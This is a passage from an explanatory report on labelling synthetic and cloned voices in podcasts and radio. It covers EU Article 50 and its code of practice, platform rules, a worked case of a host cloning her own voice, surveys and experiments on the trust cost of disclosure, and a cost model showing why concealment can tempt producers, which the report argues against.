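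The European Commission is firmer about people who join late. If a deployer can foresee that some of the audience will miss the beginning, as almost every radio station can, a notice at the beginning does not adequately inform them, and the deployer should repeat it later where possible. By the same standard, a notice that people can easily overlook is not clear enough, so a station could hardly rely on a notice on its website, which the Australian commercial radio code allows.

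The first draft of the European code, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), distinguished between short and long audio, with a threshold of 30 seconds. The second draft, the Commission's *Bozza Codice di condotta su trasparenza contenuti IA* (2026), kept the threshold, but the final code does not include it.

| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
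|---|---|---|---|
| Audio under 30 seconds | Spoken disclaimer at the beginning | Spoken disclaimer at the beginning | No separate rule; spoken disclaimer at the beginning |
| Longer audio | Spoken disclaimers at the beginning, in the middle and at the end | Spoken disclaimers at the beginning, in the middle and at the end | Spoken disclaimer at the beginning; reminders "where appropriate", at least after interruptions |
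| If there is a screen | Icon as well | Icon or label as well | Icon or label as well |
| Artistic audio | An icon is enough if there is a screen | Spoken disclaimer by the first exposure | Flexible placement, including accompanying notes |

Removing the threshold changes little for a 20-second advertisement, which needs a spoken disclaimer in every version of the code. It matters more for podcasts and radio, because under both drafts somebody who joined halfway through would have heard a disclaimer at the end, if not before. The final code doesn't require a disclaimer at the end, and a podcast without advertisements may have no interruption to prompt a reminder.

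Signatories can also replace the spoken disclosure with an "earcon", a short sound that stands for AI as an icon would on a screen. They must first explain it to the public, for example through a campaign or repeated announcements. A one-second tone interrupts a programme less than a sentence does, but listeners who missed the explanation, such as tourists, won't know what it means.

Before publishing its visual icons, the EU tested designs on people in several countries. Those with a clear word such as "modified" were significantly easier to notice and understand. The tests did not cover sounds, but a tone without words seems likely to have the same problem as an icon without them. The EU plans to develop an audio version of its icon, but until it does, a spoken sentence is the safer choice.

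About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Resemble AI, which cloned Warhol's voice, signed both the section for providers and the section for deployers. Several news publishers, such as Delfi and 15min in Lithuania, also signed the deployer section, but no national public broadcaster did. ElevenLabs and Respeecher are not on the published list, which the Commission keeps updating.

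A company that does not sign the code still has to obey Article 50. It has to show that its own methods are adequate, and it can expect more questions from the authorities. The European Commission suggests that it compare its methods with the code and explain any gaps. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but is not conclusive proof, so a signatory that discloses cloned voices only in a podcast's small print could still be fined.

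### An editor can approve a script but not a voice

Article 50 also covers AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A newspaper does not have to label such text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects a proper review that includes fact-checking. A quick grammar check or a check by another AI system is not enough.

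This exemption covers text but not audio. If an editor checks an AI-written article about hospital closures and the paper then has a clone of its health correspondent's voice read it aloud, the recording needs a label even though the article doesn't. This makes sense, because an editor can confirm that the figures are right, but the correspondent still didn't read them. Media companies used to the text exemption could easily overlook this when they add an audio button to the page.

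In the BBC's football pilot, staff checked both the scripts and the recordings. The programme was British, but under EU rules that checking would have exempted a published script from labelling. The synthetic voice might still have needed a disclosure, depending on whether a realistic generic voice counts as a deep fake.

The Washington Post's personalised podcast uses a second model to check its scripts, which would not count as human review. But the text rule applies only to published text, and the guidelines exclude news summaries that a chatbot writes for a single user. A script written for one listener's podcast might be exempt for the same reason. The rule would then be stricter for an AI summary on a newspaper's website, which anybody can check, than for one that only a single person hears.

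Like the Australian radio code, Article 50 may let a human newsreader deliver an AI-written bulletin without disclosing that AI wrote it. The audio is a recording of a human, so it is not a deep fake, and the text rule may not apply if the station never publishes the script in writing.

### Rules outside the EU

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, resembles the part of Article 50 that deals with providers. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer a free tool for detecting it. They must also let users add a visible or audible disclosure. The 2025 amendment postponed the start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the day Article 50 also starts to apply.

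Because this disclosure is an option, the Act does not require a podcaster who uses one of these systems to tell listeners anything. A producer could therefore have to give listeners in Lisbon a spoken disclaimer that the Act does not require for listeners in Los Angeles.

China and India have labelling rules of their own, and a programme that complies with Article 50 does not automatically comply with theirs.

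Disclosure law governs what producers tell the audience about a synthetic voice. Voice-consent law, such as the stalled NO FAKES Act in the United States, would govern who may copy the voice. A label under Article 50 does not give a producer permission to use somebody's voice, and Bontcheva and colleagues remind signatories that other laws on consent still apply.

### A host clones her own voice

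Suppose Ana presents a daily news podcast in Lisbon and earns money from advertisements. She researches and writes Monday's six-minute script herself but has a sore throat, so she uses a clone of her own voice to read it. The episode has one advertising break.

If RSS.com hosts Ana's podcast, she does not need its AI tag, because *Guidelines for Labeling AI-Generated Content* treats the clone as a way of delivering her own work. However, RSS.com's *AI-Generated Content in Podcasting* tells podcasters to disclose audio that makes a real person seem to say things they never said. That could also cover Ana's clone, since she wrote the bulletin but never read it aloud. The exemption for cloning one's own voice is more specific, so it presumably takes priority. If she used Acast instead, she would have to disclose the clone, because Acast requires disclosure when a host's voice is replicated for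 an episode.

Apple requires Ana to disclose the clone prominently in the episode and in the metadata for both the episode and the show. Its rule covers replicas of real people and makes no exception for people who replicate themselves. The missing RSS.com tag doesn't exempt her, since her hosting company affects which tag she adds but not what she must disclose on Apple Podcasts.

EU law takes more steps to apply. Ana earns money from the podcast, so she is a deployer. The clone closely resembles an existing person, Ana, and regular listeners will assume she recorded the bulletin that morning. She could object that nothing about the bulletin is false, since the voice, the words and the decision to use the clone are all hers.

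That objection has some force, because the Commission does not say who wrote the words in its example of cloned newspaper presenters, and the clones may be saying things the real presenters never wrote. But the Commission also gives the example of a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees, and it makes no exception for executives who approve the message. The guidelines also treat how a recording was made as part of its authenticity. Although Ana's listeners would hear her real views, they would wrongly believe she had spoken the words, so the clone is probably a deep fake.

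Neither exception applies to her. A news podcast is informative, so she cannot use the lighter rule for artistic works. She checked the script thoroughly, but editorial review exempts only text. To follow the code, she would begin with a spoken disclaimer, add a label that listeners can see on their phones, and repeat the notice after the advertisement.

Ana could make most of the disclosure in one sentence that takes about four seconds to say: "You're hearing an AI copy of my voice, reading a script I wrote." She could put the same words in the episode and show descriptions to meet Apple's requirements. Listeners would also learn from them that she wrote the news herself.

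The answers change if Ana divides the work differently.

| What Ana does | RSS.com's AI tag | Apple's disclosure | EU disclosure of the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has her clone read her own script | Not required | Required | Probably required |
| Has a generic synthetic voice read her script | Required | Required | Probably required if the voice could pass for human |
| Reads an AI-written script herself | Required | Not required | Not required |
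| Has her clone replace one word she misread | Not required | Required, on a literal reading | Probably not required |

RSS.com's disclosure rule depends on who did the creative work, Apple's on whether AI made any of the sound, and the EU's on what the audience would wrongly believe. The EU's test is the hardest to apply, but it best fits the purpose of disclosure.

Suppose Ana recorded the bulletin herself but said "fifteen" arrests where her script had "fifty", and used a clone of her voice to correct it. Listeners would still be right to believe she had read the news, and they would now hear the right number. But if she used the same software to change "fifteen" to "fifty" in an interview with the police chief, they would believe he had said a number he never said. That edit would be just as short, but it would need a disclosure even if fifty was correct.

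## What surveys and experiments show about disclosure and trust

Ana's four-second disclosure might drive away some listeners. In American surveys, more people reject the idea of an AI podcast host than accept it. In many experiments, people trusted the same content less after learning that AI had helped make it, an effect called a disclosure penalty. Most of these experiments used text or pictures, however, and the few that used voices produced different estimates of the penalty's size.

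### What podcast listeners say

In June 2025 Sounds Profitable, the podcast industry's trade association, surveyed 5,034 American adults online. It asked those who had ever consumed a podcast, about three-quarters of the population, to imagine learning that one of their favourites featured AI-generated voices in its content or advertising. *How Do Humans Feel About AI Voices In Podcasting?* (Webster, 2025) reports that 47% would be less likely to continue with the podcast, including 28% who would be much less likely, while 21% would be more likely. Because the question combined content with advertising, some people may have been objecting only to synthetic voices in advertisements.

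Answers varied little by age but more by education. Of people who had not finished high school, 37% said they would be less likely to continue, compared with 49% of those with a postgraduate degree. Webster suggests that graduates are warier because AI threatens their jobs, but the survey did not test this.

Sounds Profitable's *Audio Primes* (2026) uses the same survey to compare people who mostly listen to podcasts with people who mostly watch them. Among 325 people who consumed at least three-quarters of their podcasts as audio, 48% said they would be less likely to continue and 15% said more likely. Among 476 who consumed at least three-quarters as video, 40% said less likely and 30% said more likely. Sounds Profitable also describes the 48% as people who "would stop listening", which overstates the result, because people who are less likely to continue may still do so.

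In *The AI Enthusiasm Gap* (2026), Webster argues that video audiences have grown used to artificial people on TikTok and YouTube, whereas audio listeners have only the voice. This is plausible, but the audio-first listeners were hardly more negative than podcast consumers in general. The video audience stands out more, mainly for its enthusiasm. With groups of this size, the eight-point gap in "less likely" responses is only just bigger than chance would explain, while the 15-point gap in "more likely" responses is much harder to attribute to chance.

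For its 2026 survey, Sounds Profitable asked 5,473 adults which uses of AI they found acceptable. According to Podnews' *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026), 22% accepted AI-generated podcast hosts and 51% did not. Acceptance was higher among monthly podcast consumers (29%) than among people who had never consumed a podcast (11%). The two years' questions are too different to show whether opinion has changed.

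For *The Podcast Consumer 2026* (2026), Edison Research, which studies audio audiences, asked Americans aged 13 and over who consume podcasts weekly about 12 ways of using AI to make a podcast. Hosting with an AI-generated voice came last, with 25% approving, while 48% approved of using AI to generate a script and 69% to do research. Listeners therefore seem to mind an AI voice more than an AI script, which is the reverse of RSS.com's rule for hosts who clone their own voices.

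Listeners do not seem reassured when the synthetic voice is a clone of the host's own. Edison also asked weekly consumers how they would feel if their favourite host started using an AI-generated version to present the podcast. Talkers' *Edison* (2026) reports that 66% reacted negatively, with about a third saying they would feel "deceived" and 28% "betrayed". The question, as Talkers describes it, did not specify whether the host would announce the change, so some people may have objected to the AI and others to the secrecy.

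Questions about real experiences are more informative. In the 2026 Sounds Profitable survey, 35% of adults who had come across AI-generated content said the most recent instance had surprised them. Of those who were surprised, or unsure whether they had expected it, 48% felt annoyed or tricked and 24% were unbothered. These figures cover all media. Listeners whom Edison interviewed about podcasts said they would feel "cheated" or "robbed" if a host they had believed in turned out to be AI, according to Radio Ink's *Edison’s Evolving Ear Finds Limits to AI Acceptance in Audio*. In a small pilot study by ADM+S, an Australian research centre, many participants said they felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised they had been hearing an AI voice.

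Surveys measure only the exposure to synthetic voices that people know about. In 2025, 22% of weekly podcast consumers said they had listened to an AI-narrated podcast, according to Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2025). In Coats's *Study* (2026), only 10% of people who had listened to AM/FM radio in the past month said they had heard fully AI-generated content there, the lowest figure for any of 17 media. A CADA listener who never learned that Thy's voice was synthetic would have answered no to both questions.

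People are even warier about news. Coats (2026), in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds*, reports that 12% of people are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the same share as in 2024. The survey question was not about voices, and it would not cover an article that a journalist wrote and a synthetic voice read aloud.

### Why these answers may not predict behaviour

People answering a hypothetical question about AI narration have to imagine the voice, and many probably imagine a bad one. In May 2026 Edison tested 1,005 fiction audiobook listeners, playing AI narration to one group and a human narrator to the other without telling either group how the audio was made. SSRS's *Surprise: many people prefer AI audiobooks, new study finds* names the client as Spoken, a company that makes AI audiobooks. Hill, writing for the trade site RAIN News, reports that the share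 of listeners willing to try AI narration rose from 31% to 65% after they heard samples.

Spoken had an incentive to supply good samples, and it is easy to agree to try something. Webster makes the second point about the Audio Publishers Association's surveys, in which the share of audiobook listeners willing to try AI narration fell from 77% in 2023 to 70% in 2025. Still, if listening to Spoken's samples for a few minutes can double the figure, the original answers were a poor guide to how people would react to an actual audiobook.

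A survey question also leaves out the other things that affect whether people listen. Someone who objects to AI voices in principle may still want Monday's news on the way to work, and may have no other podcast about the local council. Conversely, someone who says in a survey that an AI host would make no difference may gradually lose interest without connecting this with the voice.

Evidence about behaviour comes mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the results. The sports podcast network Blue Wire ran three versions of an advertisement for IPVanish, a virtual private network, with the same script read by the podcast's host, a hired announcer and an AI copy of the host's voice. Podnews' *Creator's Voice AI Replicas from Blue Wire Podcasts Outperform Human Voice Ads* (2026), a press release, reports that the AI copies outperformed the announcers by 26% in new paid subscriptions.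 Purchases are better evidence than stated intentions. But because the test compared a copy of a familiar voice with a stranger's real voice, the result may mainly show that listeners like their hosts. The test also did not examine whether labelling the AI voice would have put listeners off.

Radio Ink's *Study* reports that the radio company Entravision credits an openly artificial co-host, Coyotec, with a 75% rise in weekly listening among Hispanic men aged 25 to 54 at a Los Angeles station. The rise occurred from March to April of one year, and one group's listening figures can jump in a month for many reasons.

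### Experiments with voices

When listeners dislike a voice labelled as AI, they may be reacting to the sound or to the label. To separate the two effects, researchers need to vary both, so that some people hear a human voice labelled as AI.

In *Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues (2026) asked audiobook listeners to rate literary excerpts performed by AI voices or by professional actors. The ratings barely differed, and the difference did not depend on whether listeners expected a human or an artificial narrator. The best predictor of how listeners compared the two was how much they liked using technology, but it was a weak predictor.

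This is encouraging for publishers who label synthetic narration, but it does not rule out a penalty for labelling. Suppose listeners rated both human and AI narrators seven out of ten when they expected a human and six when they expected a machine. The label would have lowered every rating by one point, but expectations would have had no effect on the difference between human and AI voices, which would be zero in both cases.

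An advertising test found a larger gap between human and AI voices. Studio Resonate, an audio advertising agency, invented brands in finance, healthcare and soft drinks, and matched each human voice with an AI voice of the same gender and ethnicity. It measured quick, largely automatic reactions instead of asking for opinions. ContentGrip's *Studio Resonate reveals the real impact of AI voices in advertising* reports that human voices scored 23% higher on trust. It also concludes from a follow-up test that labelling a voice as AI can damage trust. Both findings are weak evidence because they come from a marketing site's summary of an agency's own research.

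In a larger study, Crowd React Media played two short radio announcements, one for a gas card giveaway and one for Mother's Day, to 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45. Half heard a professional voice actor and half heard an AI voice, and the researchers told them which only afterwards.

| | Heard the actor | Heard the AI voice |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the voice was human | 59% | 55% |
| Found the first announcement appealing | 60% | 61% |
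| Felt more favourable after the reveal | 48% | 25% |
| Felt less favourable after the reveal | 4% | 20% |

The two voices also scored about the same on credibility and authenticity, so the groups' very different reactions to the reveal probably came from learning the source rather than from the sound. Radio Ink quotes one person who had heard the AI voice: "It feels like the station is lying to listeners". Yet most people who heard the AI voice did not change their minds, and slightly more felt better about it than worse. The clearest result is that listeners gave the actor extra credit for being human, which would help a station that advertises its human presenters, as iHeartMedia does with its "Guaranteed Human" campaign.

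The researchers told every participant the truth about the voices, so this study cannot show what would have happened if they had said that the actor was AI. They also told participants after the announcements had played, which is more like finding out later than hearing a notice at the start. The stakes were low too, and listeners who don't mind a synthetic voice announcing a petrol giveaway may feel differently about one reading a dead woman's journal.

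The study also provides a small check on whether answers to hypothetical questions match actual reactions. When asked how they would feel about a station that used AI voices, 33% of all participants said they would feel less favourable towards it. Among those who had just heard an AI voice and learned it was AI, only 20% felt worse about the announcement.

### A label that vouches for the source

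A label can also reassure people, whether or not it should. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, published in May, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) tested this with 47 American listeners. Each heard 20 clips and marked any passages that sounded artificial. Five clips were genuine, five were entirely synthetic and ten mixed the two. A random half of the clips came with the words "This originates from a verified source", regardless of whether the speech was real.

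The label made no statistically significant difference. Listeners marked about three percentage points more of the synthetic speech without it, an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.11, where 0.2 counts as small. The effect on their ratings of the voices' quality was smaller, at 0.05. But 47 people are too few to rule out a real effect. The true difference in marking could be as large as seven points, which would matter because listeners marked only 19% of the synthetic speech overall. They also spent about half a minute less on clips with the label, possibly because it made them less careful, although they changed their marks more often on those clips.

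These participants were looking for fakes, and Erscoi and Kinnunen think this probably weakened the label's influence. An ordinary listener who sees a "Verified by Spotify" tick beside a podcast is not examining every sentence and might rely on the tick more.

### Experiments with text and images

The evidence for a disclosure penalty is stronger in other media, but it may not apply to voices. Many podcast listeners feel they know the host, while few people feel that way about the writer of a news report. That attachment could make the penalty larger or make listeners more forgiving.

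In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on research summaries. This appeared to be because others saw their work as less legitimate, meaning less in line with how such work should be done. Trust fell less among people who liked AI or were confident in its accuracy.

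LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, adds that the penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A law such as Article 50 may therefore not remove the penalty, but if competitors obey the law, honest producers won't be the only ones penalized.

Part of the penalty may come from people misunderstanding the label. Altay and Gilardi found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated largely because they assumed AI had done everything without human supervision. The label "AI voice" could similarly lead listeners to assume that AI wrote a journalist's script. Ana's wording would prevent this because it makes clear that she wrote the script.

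In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (January 2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues tested how much detail a disclosure should give. They recruited 40 people, mostly from around a research institute, to read short news articles that AI had lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read articles with a one-line notice, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group read articles with a notice of several sentences describing what the AI had done, stating that human editors had reviewed the article, and giving an address for reporting errors.

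The researchers excluded six participants who had missed the notice or not read it in at least one session, despite being told to read it. The results are for the other 34.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Paid a token to see the source, per article | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

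Only the detailed notice lowered trust. The score fell from 9.9 to 9.2 for lifestyle articles and did not change for political ones. The overall drop in subscriptions was just short of statistical significance, but the drop was significant for articles that AI had largely written.

In interviews, readers most often said they had looked up a source because the topic interested them, so the middle row is not good evidence that disclosure made them suspicious. News organisations should also want people to check when they know that AI was involved, and The Washington Post asks its podcast users to do so.

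The study is small, with fewer than 20 people seeing each kind of notice. The unlabelled articles always came first, so boredom could explain some of the changes. The detailed notice differed in content as well as length, so it is unclear what about it put readers off. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred it. Of the 11 who preferred the single line, eight wanted the option to see more detail.

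That arrangement suits audio well. The detailed notice for an article largely written by AI would take more than 20 seconds to read aloud, a long time at the start of a six-minute bulletin. A presenter could say one sentence and put the rest in the episode notes.

The reason a disclosure gives for using AI may matter as much as its length. LeeYouk describes research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the explanation was protecting someone's privacy than when it was saving money. A documentary that replaces a witness's voice to protect her might therefore lose less trust than a station that replaces a presenter to cut costs. However, Li and Lu tested only images, and even with a good explanation, people trusted organisations less when they used AI images than when they used real photographs.

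LeeYouk's own study, from November 2026, tested a prototype feed that gave social media users far more information. Creators could credit the AI tools they had used, explain why they had used them, and mark the altered parts of a picture. Viewers could also see a creator's past disclosures and the result of automatic AI detection. Fifteen creators uploaded posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers each assessed nine posts.

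Creators said the credits helped them explain their decisions precisely, and viewers used them to judge trustworthiness. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. This is sensible, because a producer can openly clone a politician's voice and still get the quotation wrong. The study is too small to show whether such credits reduce the disclosure penalty. Someone listening in a car also could not inspect them.

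### What happens to material without a label

When only some synthetic voices are labeled, listeners may take a missing label as a sign that a voice is real, and they would be partly right. Suppose 30 of 100 podcast episodes use synthetic voices and producers label 20 of those 30. An episode chosen at random from all 100 has a 30% chance of using a synthetic voice, but among the 80 unlabeled episodes the chance is 10 in 80, or 12.5%.

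Listeners have reason to trust those 80 episodes somewhat more than before, but not completely. They will also trust the ten undisclosed synthetic voices more because the other 20 producers labeled theirs. Those ten may be the ones that most needed a label, since a producer with something to hide is less likely to add one.

Researchers have found this effect with other kinds of label. When only some items carry a warning that they are disputed, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, even after an explanation of how the labelling works. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) calls this the implied truth effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because a warning that a claim is disputed is quite different from a notice about how a recording was made.

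An experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which LeeYouk summarises, is closer because it used AI labels on pictures. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, but also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with a labelled AI image. People treated a label about the picture as if it were about the accuracy of the claim. The Australian radio code requires no label when a human newsreader delivers a script written by AI, so listeners could make the same mistake and believe an inaccurate script.

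There is no equally direct test for voices. The closest is Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment, but its label was a reassurance, so leaving it off might have made listeners suspicious. Listeners did mark slightly more of the synthetic speech in clips without the label, but this is the same three-point difference that could be due to chance.

Labels might also have the opposite effect, by reminding listeners that any voice could be fake. In listening tests by Lavan and colleagues, people doubted real voices more when convincing clones were among them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how complete listeners think the labelling is. Listeners who think every synthetic voice is labelled will trust the rest, while those who think most producers ignore the rule will mainly take a few labels as a warning about everything else.

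For now, there is good reason to assume that labelling is incomplete. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads carrying standard signals of AI origin received a label. A third of the deepfakes that experts identified in the sample had a platform label. Apple's rule has left similar gaps in podcasting.

Mixing human and AI material also affects trust in the material labelled as AI. Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If this holds for audio, listeners would trust a labelled synthetic voice less among human presenters than on a station where every presenter was synthetic. Labelling would also lower trust in cloned lines in documentaries, which usually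 place them among genuine recordings.

A film such as *Roadrunner* can avoid incomplete labelling because one director controls all of it. If Neville had captioned all three cloned lines, viewers would rightly have trusted the rest of the narration more.

### When concealment pays

A disclosure penalty gives producers a reason to stay silent. Suppose that disclosing a synthetic voice lowers the audience's trust by *d* points. Concealing it has no effect on trust unless somebody exposes it, which happens with probability *p* and lowers trust by *e* points. The average loss from concealment is *p* × *e* points, which is smaller than the loss from disclosure whenever *p* × *e* is below *d*.

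The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Situation | *d* | *e* | *p* | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure is unlikely | 5 | 20 | 10% | 5 | 2 | Conceal |
| More people check | 5 | 20 | 40% | 5 | 8 | Disclose |
| Exposure does more damage | 5 | 60 | 10% | 5 | 6 | Disclose |
| The audience barely minds a notice | 1 | 20 | 10% | 1 | 2 | Disclose |

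In the first row, exposure harms the producer four times as much as disclosure does, but the producer is still better off concealing. Disclosing is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above *d* divided by *e*, which is 25%.

The research gives only a rough idea of the real values of *d* and *e*. For *d*, the one-line disclosure in Prajod and colleagues' study caused no measurable loss, while Schilke and Reimann consistently found a loss of trust. The evidence for *e* is that some listeners say they would feel deceived or betrayed, but none of these surveys compares listeners who are told about a synthetic voice with listeners who find out later. In a useful experiment, researchers would tell one group about the voice at the start, let another discover it from a news report weeks later, and measure how many in each group kept listening.

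An undisclosed synthetic voice is much more likely to be exposed in a daily programme than in a few lines of a film. Listeners are poor at recognising clones by ear, but each broadcast gives a journalist, a rival or an unhappy employee another opportunity to reveal one. If the risk were only 1% per show, the chance of exposure over 120 shows would be about 70%, so a daily presenter like Thy is hard to hide for long. Neville, who used three cloned lines in a film, has still publicly identified only one of them.

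Fines also make concealment less worthwhile. Suppose disclosure would cost a studio €10,000 in lost advertising and exposure would cost it €40,000. Concealment then pays if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If the studio has a turnover of €2 million and exposure always brings the maximum EU fine of €60,000, the total cost of exposure rises to €100,000, and concealment pays only if the chance is below 10%. In practice, authorities will not catch everyone or always impose the maximum fine, so the fine will deter less than this.

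The calculation also uses averages, although a small company may not survive the bad outcome. A producer who could absorb a loss of five points but would go out of business after losing 60 should disclose even when concealment seems to have the smaller average loss. The calculation counts only the producer's own losses, but an exposed voice clone can also make listeners suspicious of other people's genuine recordings, and the journalists named on the programme may suffer for their managers' decision.

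It also treats any loss of trust as harm, when some of that trust may have been a mistake. If listeners trusted an AI-written health podcast because they thought a doctor was speaking, they should trust it less once they learn otherwise. That loss of trust benefits them, even though it hurts the producer.

Above all, the calculation leaves out the audience's right to know what it is hearing. If nobody could ever expose a cloned voice, *p* would be zero and concealment would appear to have no downside. Yet those listeners would be the worst off, because they would go on believing something false about who was speaking and never have the chance to object.
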